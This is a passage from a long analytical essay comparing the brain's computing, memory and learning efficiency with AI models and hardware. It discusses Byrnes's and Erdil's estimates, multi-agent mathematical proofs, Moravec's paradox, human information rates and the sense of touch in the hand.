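The same model puts much more strain on memory. If each parameter takes up one byte, the chip has to fetch 30 gigabytes for every token, or 600 gigabytes per second, which is 60% of the RTX 4090's memory bandwidth. The card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so the model would fit only if its parameters were compressed to fewer bits. A company that serves many users at once can fetch each parameter once and use it in a hundred conversations, which reduces the bandwidth needed per conversation but not the arithmetic. A computer running a single mind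 can't share fetches across conversations this way.

The table compares this example with two real models, at the same speed and with one byte per parameter.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | FLOP/s | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 | 175 | 7e12 | 175 | 3,500 |
| The example above | 30 | 30 | 1.2e12 | 30 | 600 |
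| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 1,100 | 55 | 2.2e12 | 1,100 | 1,100 |

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, on 1 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports that it scored 323 on a general index of ability, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about six months earlier. The best public model scored 368. Ergo is far more capable than GPT-3 and needs less than a third of the arithmetic. But it needs six times as much memory, enough to fill 35 of Nvidia's newer RTX 5090 gaming cards, which hold 32 gigabytes each.

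These figures leave out the arithmetic for attending to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. Even so, a model close to the best in the world uses a few hundred times less arithmetic than Carlsmith's figure for the brain.

Such a model would settle premise 3 if it could think as well as a person in every respect, but even more capable models fall short. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its own index of ability, on real tasks from its staff's work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees. Better training might supply what the models lack without increasing the computing power needed to run them, or they might need much more of it.

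### Long reasoning and many agents

Models can also make up for weaker thinking by doing more of it. A reasoning model may write many thousands of tokens of working before it answers. This raises the FLOP/s the model needs only if it has to keep pace with a person. If a question takes a person an hour and a model a million tokens, the model has to write about 280 tokens a second to finish in the same time. With 30 billion active parameters, that takes 1.7e13 FLOP/s, still about 60 times less than Carlsmith's figure.

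The largest published example is from September 2026, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians had worked on it for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes roughly 10,000 agents, copies of one model that could run code and message each other. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, the total would be 880,000 hours, or about a century, of agent time. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because OpenAI moved some agents over from other problems during the run.

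The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 41 tokens a second each. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but if it has 100 billion active parameters, writing those tokens took 2.6e22 FLOP, which a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in ten months. If it has a trillion, the brain would need eight years. The agents also had to read each other's messages and the output of their programs. If they read ten tokens for every one they wrote, the brain would need 9 to 90 years to do both the reading and the writing.

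So the proof took no more computing than one brain does in a long lifetime, and mathematicians have surely spent many lifetimes on the problem. This supports premise 3, at least for mathematics. But as with driving, the result depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power. On Byrnes's estimate of 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s, the proof took as much computing as one brain does in 90 to 9,000 years.

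A related question about fluids without viscosity took fewer agents. Nearly 100 of them settled it in the same week after working for about 50 hours, or about seven months of agent time in total.

The cost was also modest. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens alone would cost $6.5 million, or about $7 per agent per hour. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

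Running thousands of agents together also uses the hardware more efficiently, because they can share each fetch from memory. Memory and the links between chips matter so much for running agents that Epoch AI now measures them along with FLOP/s. By its new index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for low-precision arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

### How fast models are shrinking

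The number of parameters needed for a given level of ability has been falling quickly. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained a family of small reference models and used them to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match another model's test scores. They divided that number by the other model's actual parameter count and called the result the other model's capability density. A 2-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

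They applied this to 29 open models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density available at any time followed the formula

ln(density) = A × t + B,

where t is the time in days and A is about 0.007. Density therefore doubles every 99 days, or 3.3 months, and rises about twelvefold in a year. In one case, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched one with 7 billion that had come out four months earlier.

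Later comparisons give very different rates. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, quotes a doubling time of about 3.5 months from 2025, and says that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on reasoning tests. That tenfold reduction over three years means the size halved about every 11 months, whereas the quoted rate would have reduced it more than a thousandfold.

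A table from Epoch AI suggests, by contrast, that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance is falling quickly. It lists GPT-4, from June 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI has never confirmed. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with only 27 billion parameters, was rated slightly higher by users who voted on pairs of answers. That is 67 times fewer parameters, which implies that the number needed halved every two months. This rate may be an overestimate, since GPT-4 may have been unusually inefficient and users who vote on short answers may miss some of a small model's mistakes.

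Whatever the rate, extrapolating it very far would be a mistake. If size kept halving every 3.3 months for ten years, a model with 100 billion parameters would shrink to about one parameter.

Li also found that the number of parameters needed to store facts hasn't shrunk. He tested models from different years on 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a small museum opened, and newer models answered no more of them correctly than older models of the same size. Nobody can work out such a date by reasoning, so a model has to store it, which takes about 9 bits even if the likely range of years is already stored. Other researchers have found that models store 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter.

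In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number of active ones. A model can therefore store a lot of knowledge without doing much more arithmetic for each token, but it needs the memory to hold it. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers had been cited 10 to 50 times. It is unclear how much storing such facts matters for human-level thinking, because people don't know most of them either. A person would look them up, and a model with internet access can do the same.

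### What runs on one graphics card

In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, with the best models of any size. The card could match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. One of the models that fit was Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, in the version from July 2025, which has only about 3 billion active parameters. It scored about the same as o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model of December 2024:

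| Test | o1 (December 2024) | Qwen3 30B (July 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 75% | 71% | 85% |
| Broad academic knowledge | 84% | 81% | 87% |
| Index of general ability | 52 | 53 | 69 |
| Rating from users' votes | 1398 | 1382 | 1461 |

Qwen3 30B needs about 1.2e11 FLOP/s to generate 20 tokens a second, about 8,000 times less than Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Many people with a degree in another subject would do worse than the model on the science questions.

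If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, one card could now run models as good as the best public ones of the first half of 2026 or slightly earlier. That estimate is probably too generous, as Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. *How far behind are open models?* found evidence of this for open models of all sizes. Across 17 tests, they were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions.

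Experts on running models at home also expect a longer wait for demanding work. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicted that it would take roughly 18 months for one RTX 5090 to match GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026. A model running on a single card can therefore answer hard exam questions well, but it is further behind on long agent tasks. It will also store fewer obscure facts than a large model as long as Li's finding holds.

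### Byrnes's forecast and the brain's memory

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a machine as good at science as von Neumann could run on one RTX 4090. He gave 85% to a weaker claim, that a gaming computer bought in 2033 could run such a machine at a fifth of human speed or better.

The forecast depends on his argument that the brain stores little information. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to about 100 gigabytes with little loss, and that it contains 100 times as much about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any person knows. A person would therefore hold about 1 gigabyte of such knowledge. He estimated that this knowledge takes up at least a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes. As a check, he noted that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate the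 same amount, and he thought that rate was too high if anything.

Ten gigabytes spread over 100 trillion synapses is only about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes's main explanation is that synapses also do calculations. If the brain uses one piece of knowledge in a thousand different calculations, it may need a thousand synapses to store that knowledge. The clearest example is the visual cortex, where each small patch has to learn separately how to detect edges, while an artificial network can learn this once and apply it everywhere.

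One reader objected that the argument was circular. Inferring the brain's storage from GPT-3 required assuming that GPT-3 already contained everything a person needs for language, which was a large part of what the argument was meant to estimate.

Another reader brought up Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimated that the text alone would take about 3 gigabytes when compressed, and perhaps much more, because Peek could also memorise phone books, which are hard to compress. In June 2024, Byrnes called his 10-gigabyte limit "pretty shaky" and raised it to 100 gigabytes.

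He kept the forecast at 75%, saying that he had already allowed for such errors. But 100 gigabytes no longer fits on the card he chose. The computer could keep most of it on a disk, which is roughly a hundred times slower than the card's memory. Byrnes could reply that most knowledge goes unused at any moment, and Ergo does use only 5% of its parameters for each token. But it uses a different 5% for the next token, so all of them have to be in fast memory. At 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter, a model would need 200 to 400 billion parameters to store 100 gigabytes of knowledge, several times too many for one card.

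Jacob Cannell had already told Byrnes that compressing the brain's memory would increase the arithmetic, and he explained this objection more fully in the comments. He argued that fast programs are almost never compact. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it must use all its parameters to compute the colour of one point. A lookup table takes far more space but finds the colour almost at once. He thinks the brain similarly uses many synapses to reduce the amount of computation it has to do.

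He also estimated the memory bandwidth required. A card running a single mind would use each synapse's strength once and fetch it again for the next step, so a model with 1e14 synapses would need about 1e14 bytes per second, the bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s. A computer engineer who works on AI chips made a similar calculation and concluded that about 960 data-centre cards, most of them needed only for their memory, could hold and run a brain-sized network. He put the cost at around $50 million.

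Byrnes replied that a program need not copy the brain synapse by synapse. He also compared the arithmetic per thought. He took 3e11 FLOP for GPT-3 to process one token and learn from it, and guessed that this corresponds to a thought of 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex does 1e14 FLOP/s, a tenth of it would do 3e12 FLOP in that time, ten times as much as GPT-3. He argued that if the brain stored things wastefully to save arithmetic, it should use less arithmetic than GPT-3. But his figure for GPT-3 is too low, because learning from a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, which comes to 1e12 FLOP. With that figure and the low end of his brain estimate, 1e13 FLOP/s, GPT-3 uses more than the brain does, so the comparison doesn't settle which uses less.

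Since then, developers have moved in the direction Cannell described, towards models with a great many parameters, few of them active at once. But they have not needed anything close to one parameter per synapse. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, about a hundredth of the number of synapses in a brain. So far, Byrnes's forecast for arithmetic looks more likely to be right than it did in 2023, while his forecast for memory looks less likely. Byrnes himself thought he was most likely to be wrong because researchers might never find some principle that saves the brain orders of magnitude of computing, and might make up for it with sheer size.

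The Metaculus median of 3e17 FLOP/s now looks much too high if we count only arithmetic. If OpenAI's 10,000 agents ran on a model with 100 billion active parameters, they used about 8e16 FLOP/s in total to write their tokens, so 3e17 FLOP/s would be enough for more than 35,000 such agents. With a trillion active parameters, it would still be enough for 3,700. The median could turn out right only if matching humans takes a large team of agents per person replaced, or much bigger models than these.

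### A lifetime of learning

Running a model is only part of the cost, since somebody first has to train it. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, estimated how much computing a person uses to learn. He took 100 trillion synapses, each firing 1 to 100 times a second, which gives the brain 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the lifetime total is

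1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP.

His firing rates are higher than Carlsmith's. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the total would be only 1e22 to 1e23.

Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, three times as much as running it. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8e25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5e26 FLOP in 2025. The leading developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models, but the totals have probably kept rising. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure, which covers both training and running models, has been growing fourfold a year.

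| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Total by age 30 (FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B used | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 1e22 | 3,800 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | 38 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 1e17 | 1e26 | about two fifths | 5 times as much |
| 1e20 | 1e29 | 1/2,600 | 1/200 |

Erdil concluded that the brain must have better algorithms than current AI models. He attributed differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. Current models match or exceed the brain's computing power and have far more data. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, he wrote, "we would have superhuman AIs".

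The argument is sound for most estimates of the brain's computing power but fails for the highest. If the brain runs at 1e20 FLOP/s, as Sanders and Allyn-Feuer thought, no company has come close to using as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime, and the brain's advantage could simply be its size.

Erdil thought language models are better than the brain at some things, and pointed out that many can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them. Since he wrote in December 2024, the Navier–Stokes proof has shown that a model can do better than people in at least one demanding field. The part of his conclusion that still holds is that people learn much more from much less data.

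### How much data people need

Suppose someone hears or reads 30,000 words a day. By age 30, they will have taken in about 330 million words, or 440 million tokens. Llama 3.1 was trained on 35,000 times as many tokens.

People also learn by looking at things. If each of the million detections per image that Moravec counted in the retina is one bit, the eyes send the brain about 800 terabytes in 30 years of waking life. That is more than the roughly 60 terabytes of text that Llama 3.1 was trained on. But people who are blind from birth learn to reason and speak as well as anyone else, so most of that visual data can't be necessary for general thinking.

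Evolution didn't supply much knowledge either, because the human genome is too small to hold it. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs come to 750 megabytes at two bits each. Erdil argues that the genome has room for the brain's general layout, some instincts and a method of learning. He thinks the method evolution found is excellent.

The amount of data also explains most of the dispute over the computing needed for training versus running. Byrnes compares a person's 20 years of learning with one year of work, and his ratio is only about 20 because a brain does roughly as much computing in a year of learning as in a year of work. The figure of several hundred million for AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated it from language models.

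For a real model, the ratio is easy to work out. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, and running takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes. The number of parameters cancels, so

ratio = 3 × tokens in training ÷ tokens written in a year.

A model generating 20 tokens a second produces 630 million tokens a year, so the ratio for Llama 3.1 is about 74,000. That is thousands of times higher than a person's but thousands of times lower than Karnofsky's figure, which would require far more training data than anyone has used. Newer models are also trained on the results of their own attempts at problems, which adds to the computation training takes.

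Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, has suggested that the brain is a huge network that gets very little training for its size, because early humans could not live long enough to train it further. DeepMind found in 2022 that, for a given amount of training computing, a language model does best with about 20 tokens of data per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 100 trillion parameters would need 2e15 tokens. If one token corresponds to one thought of 0.3 seconds, having that many thoughts would take about 20 million years.

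Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He thinks the brain's capacity is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests, that people's skills often stop improving long before they die, and that the cortex learns too differently from a language model for the same rule to apply. The first reason is weaker than it looks, because even a model of 200 to 400 billion parameters, enough to store Byrnes's 100 gigabytes, would need about 40,000 to 80,000 years of thoughts by the same rule. The third is harder to answer because nobody has tested the rule on anything like a brain.

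Cannell gives a similar explanation, based on which resources are scarce. He estimates that the language areas of the brain use 1e21 to 1e22 FLOP to learn, compared with 3e23 for GPT-3, and that they learn from several hundred times less text. Large networks learn more from each example than small ones do, so a brain with plenty of synapses and little time should be large and learn from few examples. A company with plenty of text and expensive memory should train a smaller network on more examples, and companies mostly do. If that is the whole explanation, people can learn from little data because their brains are large, and a machine that did the same would need a lot of memory, which would count against the claim that general thinking needs only modest hardware.

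If the talent comes from a better algorithm, the hardware could be very modest. With a human ratio of 20, one RTX 4090 running for 20 years would perform 5e22 FLOP, about a sixth of what it took to train GPT-3. Twenty cards could do the same work in a year if it could be divided neatly among them. Byrnes concluded that ordinary computers might then be enough to train AGI from scratch as well as run it.

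Learning to drive shows how the two explanations differ. A teenager needs a few dozen hours of practice. Comparing this with a self-driving car company's billions of miles is unfair, because the teenager has already spent 17 years learning how the world works. But Byrnes argues that the gap remains even in a fair comparison, because no existing program could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, he says, companies would have taken that far easier route.

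One critic replied that the program's size is a large part of the problem. He gave about a 60% chance that a much bigger version of an existing learning program could drive as well as a person after roughly two years of varied real driving. The bigger program would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current car computer, so it would not fit in a car. He also agreed that some ideas are still missing, particularly for building a model of the world that carries over to new places. Two years of driving is far less than billions of miles, but still several hundred times a teenager's 30 hours.

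## Why perception and movement may be harder than reasoning

A teenager can learn to drive in 30 hours partly because they already know how to see, judge distances and control their limbs. Hans Moravec thought these skills were the hardest part of a mind to build. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to make it see and move as well as a one-year-old. Other researchers made similar observations in the 1980s, and people now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

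Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving how animals sense and move for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because a great deal of unconscious knowledge supports it.

If he was right, the paradox comes partly from the standard a machine has to meet. Nearly everyone is very good at walking and recognising faces, so a machine has to be very good at them to match us. People are bad at arithmetic, so the standard there is low. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. A computer calculated more than a billion digits in 1989.

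### Computing power, learning and physical parts

People use the paradox to support three different claims: that perception and movement take more computing power than reasoning, that they are harder to program or learn, and that they need better physical parts.

Moravec's early work was mostly about computing power. *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic* suggests that his original meaning was close to a claim about computing power, but that people use the term differently today. In 1976 he estimated that vision would need far more computing power than a PDP-10 had, while the reasoning programs of the time ran on that sort of machine.

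Some people now argue that reasoning is harder than perception and movement. The reasoning programs of the 1970s worked only in tiny artificial worlds. For example, STRIPS, which Moravec admired, could plan how to stack blocks. Reasoning about the real world needed language models that run in data centres, while a computer that fits in a car can handle the perception and control needed for driving. GPT-4 still often reasoned badly, although by one rough estimate it used 1e14 FLOP for a single answer.

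The arithmetic doesn't support this very well. Tesla's AI4 car computer can do 1e14 operations in a fifth of a second, which is about 400 times the rate a model with 30 billion active parameters needs to write 20 tokens a second. The largest models don't fit in cars mainly because they need too much memory.

Reasoning takes a lot of computing when the problem is hard. If the model that OpenAI used for the Navier–Stokes problem has 100 billion active parameters, writing the agents' tokens took as many operations as AI4 performs in about 20 months. But most reasoning can be given more time, whereas perception has to meet a minimum speed, since a driver, for example, has to see the road in time to brake. Neither reasoning nor perception always needs more computing than the other.

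The paradox better supports the claim that perception and movement are harder to program or learn. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of AI, wrote in 1986 that we are "least aware of what our minds do best". Nobody can explain to a programmer how they recognise a chair, although a chess player can explain the rules of chess.

Machine learning avoids this problem only where it has data to learn from. Nathan Lambert, a researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), wrote in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?* (2023) that developers can't collect robot data from the internet as they do text, and usually have to create it themselves. He also pointed out that a language model can specify which object a robot should pick up, but not what voltages to send to its motors.

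The difficulty of teaching machines to move may have little to do with evolution. People have written trillions of words because writing is useful to other people, but they have had no reason to record the commands their nerves send to their muscles. If they had recorded those commands, machines might have learned movement more easily than conversation.

Moravec's paradox is least informative about a robot's physical parts, because Moravec compared skills. A robot with perfect hands that it can't control would fit his observation as well as one with clumsy hands. People now often say that choosing a move is the easy part for a chess-playing robot and moving the piece is the hard part. But if the robot drops a bishop, that alone doesn't show whether the gripper or the software was at fault.

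### Erdil's version

Erdil thinks Moravec's explanation is incomplete, because old skills aren't always hard for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange data far faster than people can. Erdil argues that to be hard for machines, a skill must also have been under strong selection. Seeing and moving well were valuable from the start. But an animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection for better communication was weak until human culture began to develop quickly.

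The genome is too small to specify the brain's connections, so evolution can't have set them one by one the way training sets a neural network's parameters. Erdil instead compares evolution to a search for the best design of a network and the best way to train it, where the design includes the eyes, ears and limbs.

This may understate how much animals inherit. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so its genome must supply most of a working controller for its legs, even if the genome can't specify every neural connection. For skills that evolved long ago, evolution may have provided a very good starting point as well as a good method of learning. A robot would then have to get the equivalent of both from its designers or its training.

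Erdil uses this to guess which tasks will be hard for machines. Strong selection for a skill leaves little variation between people, and people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the average, so heavily selected skills look easy. People's bodies hardly ever differ tenfold in how efficiently they use energy, but one mathematician may easily produce ten times as much research as another. Erdil therefore expects machines to master a task earlier if people with the same amount of training differ greatly in how well they do it.

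Erdil calls this one signal among many, and it can conflict with his others. Surgeons with similar training may differ a great deal in skill, which should make surgery one of the earlier tasks to be automated. Erdil expects it to be one of the later ones because it takes dexterity. The signal also depends on evolution being able to keep improving a skill for as long as selection lasted. If evolution found the best possible design early, as Erdil admits it might have, a skill's age would be a poor guide to how hard it is to copy.

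### His predictions in late 2026

In December 2024, Erdil predicted that machines would first take over, partly or completely, software engineering, abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, art that needs no physical skill, and large parts of senior management. He expected machines to help managers rather than replace them, and to take over the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later.

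He has been right about mathematics. AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 and in November proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He has also been right about software, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The evidence on research as a whole is less clear. Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work in November, and none met its standard for employees. Mechanics, plumbers and surgeons still do most of their work with their own hands.

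This is a fairly easy test to pass. Language models were already good at programming and improving quickly at mathematics when Erdil wrote, and the simpler prediction that machines would first take over work done on a computer would have produced much the same list. Teachers and pharmacists would make a better test, because they usually work in person but need little dexterity. Erdil's theory implies that machines should take over their work before a plumber's, while the simpler prediction does not.

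Driving is partial evidence against his view. He expected any job that demands a lot of perception and sensorimotor skill to be difficult to automate, yet Waymo was running driverless taxis before AI could do most of a programmer's work, although getting there took Waymo more than ten years. Driving demands a lot of perception but very little dexterity, since the car's computer only has to steer, accelerate and brake. Handling objects may therefore be unusually hard, and perception much less so.

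### A critique from 2026

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from January 2026, he points out that nobody has tested it by measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines.

He thinks it seems true because of the tasks that researchers choose to discuss. Measuring the brightness of a picture and playing noughts and crosses are easy for both people and computers, so nobody writes about them. Predicting share prices and deciphering lost scripts are hard for both, so serious researchers mostly avoid them. That leaves tasks like football, which is easy for people but hard for robots, and searching the web, which is hard for people but easy for computers.

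Suppose half of 400 tasks are easy for people and half are easy for machines, with no relation between the two. About 100 tasks will be easy for both, 100 hard for both, 100 easy only for people and 100 easy only for machines. If researchers ignore the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every task they discuss will be easy for one and hard for the other, and the paradox will seem to be a general rule.

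Narayanan's argument is strong against the general rule that whatever people find hard is easy for machines, but weaker against Moravec's own observation, which compared reasoning with perception and movement. Someone could test that observation by listing many tasks of each kind, including the boring ones, and recording when machines learned to do them, but nobody seems to have done this either. Narayanan's examples suggest that the result would be mixed, since judging brightness is a perception task that is easy for machines and deciphering a script is a reasoning task that is hard for them.

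He also points to the history of computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012 neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects, and people stopped using vision as an example. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas before Moravec published his book. Narayanan attributes the delay to the need for graphics processors, which AI researchers had only recently started to use.

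Someone who relied on Moravec's paradox in 2011 would have wrongly expected computer vision to stay hard. But the same history supports what Moravec told McCarthy in 1976, that computers were too slow for vision. If the ideas existed in the 1980s but had to wait for faster processors, then a lack of computing power was what held vision back. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and that people may be wrong to count on the paradox to protect manual jobs.

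He is just as doubtful that reasoning is easy. Programs like STRIPS worked only where the rules were complete and failed in ordinary situations that required common sense. He suspects that AI is limited by a lack of ways to check its work. Nobody can judge millions of legal arguments as quickly as a chess program can score its practice games.

When he wrote this, Narayanan also called superhuman AI reasoning a myth, which proved wrong for mathematics by the end of that year. His point about checking still holds, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line and run a program to see whether it works. That point therefore explains the successes in mathematics and software that Erdil describes, without appeal to evolution.

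The two explanations lead to different predictions about old skills that are easy to check and new skills that are hard to check. Walking is an old skill, but a simulator can immediately detect whether a robot has fallen over, and in 2023 Lambert listed walking on four legs among the recent successes of reinforcement learning. Running a company is a new skill, but it can take years to find out whether a decision was good, and AI has made less progress there than in mathematics. Both cases favour Narayanan's view, though two examples chosen after the fact are weak evidence.

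### Ten bits per second

We can also compare thinking with sensing by how much information each handles. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion.

One of their examples is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. They counted only differences that matter to the task, so they ignored how hard the typist hits each key.

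To check whether slow fingers were the limit, they looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A cube has about 4.3e19 possible arrangements, which is 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold, so he took it in at 11.8 bits per second. Other activities gave similar figures:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
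| Playing Tetris at the highest level | about 7 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects shown for half a second | 30 to 50 |

The sensory figure comes from the cones, the eye's cells for daylight vision. A cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, so it has roughly 100 distinguishable levels, or 6.6 bits. The voltage can change fast enough to give 40 independent readings a second. That makes about 270 bits per second for each cone, and 1.6 billion for the 6 million cones in one eye. Zheng and Meister say the ratio of the sensory rate to the behavioural rate, about 100 million, may be "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

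The ratio is probably too high, because the two sides are measured differently. The typist's output is counted as only 1 bit per character because English is predictable. Ordinary scenes are predictable too, since neighbouring points usually look alike and change little from moment to moment, but the figure for the cones is the most they could transmit. A high-definition film streams at about 5 million bits per second, according to The New York Times (2024), and people rarely notice what the compression has removed. At that rate, the ratio would be about 500,000, which would still need explaining.

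Other scientists have mostly questioned the figure for behaviour. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. He and a colleague later published *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, a reply in Nature Neuroscience. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) cites the reply as an example of resistance to the low figure. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, was more favourable. He told Scientific American that nature seems to have built "a speed limit into our conscious thoughts".

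An older experiment suggests how much the unconscious part could add. In *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More*, Roos, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2011) had a professional dancer perform several sequences twice each, and tracked 37 markers on her body 120 times a second. They predicted each position from the two before it, so that steady motion added nothing to the total. They measured how much of the remaining movement was the same in both performances, since accidental movements should not repeat. The result was between 640 and 1,653 bits per second, and close to zero when they compared two different dances.

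These figures come from a single dancer, and some of the repetition may be due to the mechanics of her body, because a swinging leg tends to follow the same path each time. They are still around a hundred times higher than Zheng and Meister's. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of figures. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn. Each turn also needs the fingers to grip, push and correct, but the spinal cord, the cerebellum, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism handle this without further choices.

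On this view, 10 bits per second measures how fast people choose what to do, and the dancer's figure is closer to how much control the movement takes. A robot told to "pick up the cup" has been given the choice but still has to supply all the control. That fits the claim that movement is harder to program than it looks, because people notice their choices and not the control needed to carry them out.

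Thinking can take a lot of computing power even when it produces few bits. The answer to whether the Riemann hypothesis is true is a single bit, and mathematicians have failed to find it for more than 160 years. The amount of sensory data also doesn't put vision beyond today's computers. Six million cones giving 40 readings a second produce 2.4e8 readings per second. At the 100 instructions that Moravec allowed for each detection in the retina, processing them would take 2.4e10 operations per second, and AI4 can do 20,000 times as many.

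Zheng and Meister are puzzled that such slow behaviour needs so many neurons. The prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for planning and decisions, has about as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies. Yet a model with only 2,000 simulated neurons can reproduce many results from experiments in which monkeys make simple decisions. Zheng and Meister suggest that these experiments may be too simple to reveal what the area does. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister gives the example of a driver whose eyes dart between the mirrors and the speedometer. Each glance requires a different 10 bits of information, and it may take a great many neurons to keep switching between them. If so, conscious thought takes a lot of computing despite its low output.

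The same figure gives a low estimate of how much people remember. Someone who took in 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, well within Byrnes's original limit of 10 gigabytes for the brain. Zheng and Meister considered whether people might also learn a great deal unconsciously. They cite kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose brains adapted to a narrower range of angles. Learning that range perfectly takes only about 2 bits. But a range of angles is unusually simple to learn. Learning to walk or catch a ball involves much more, and an estimate based on typing and memory contests leaves out most of that learning.

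## Sensors: what machines can see and feel

A person quickly decides to pick up a cup, but then relies on the skin of the fingers for much of the information needed to keep it from slipping. Most robots have good cameras but little or no sense of touch, so touch is the best test of the claim that sensing is harder to engineer than thinking.

### Touch in the human hand

About 17,000 nerve fibres carry touch signals from the hairless skin of a hand. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, says about 1,000 of them are in each fingertip. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) describes four types. Slowly adapting fibres keep firing while pressure lasts, and rapidly adapting fibres fire when it changes.

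| Type | Area of skin | Responds to | Helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA1 | 2–4 mm across | steady pressure | edges, curves and texture |
| RA1 | 3–5 mm across | changes in contact | noticing small slips |
| SA2 | large, with blurred borders | stretching of the skin | direction of a force, finger posture |
| RA2 | a whole finger or the hand | fast vibration | feeling through a tool or pen |

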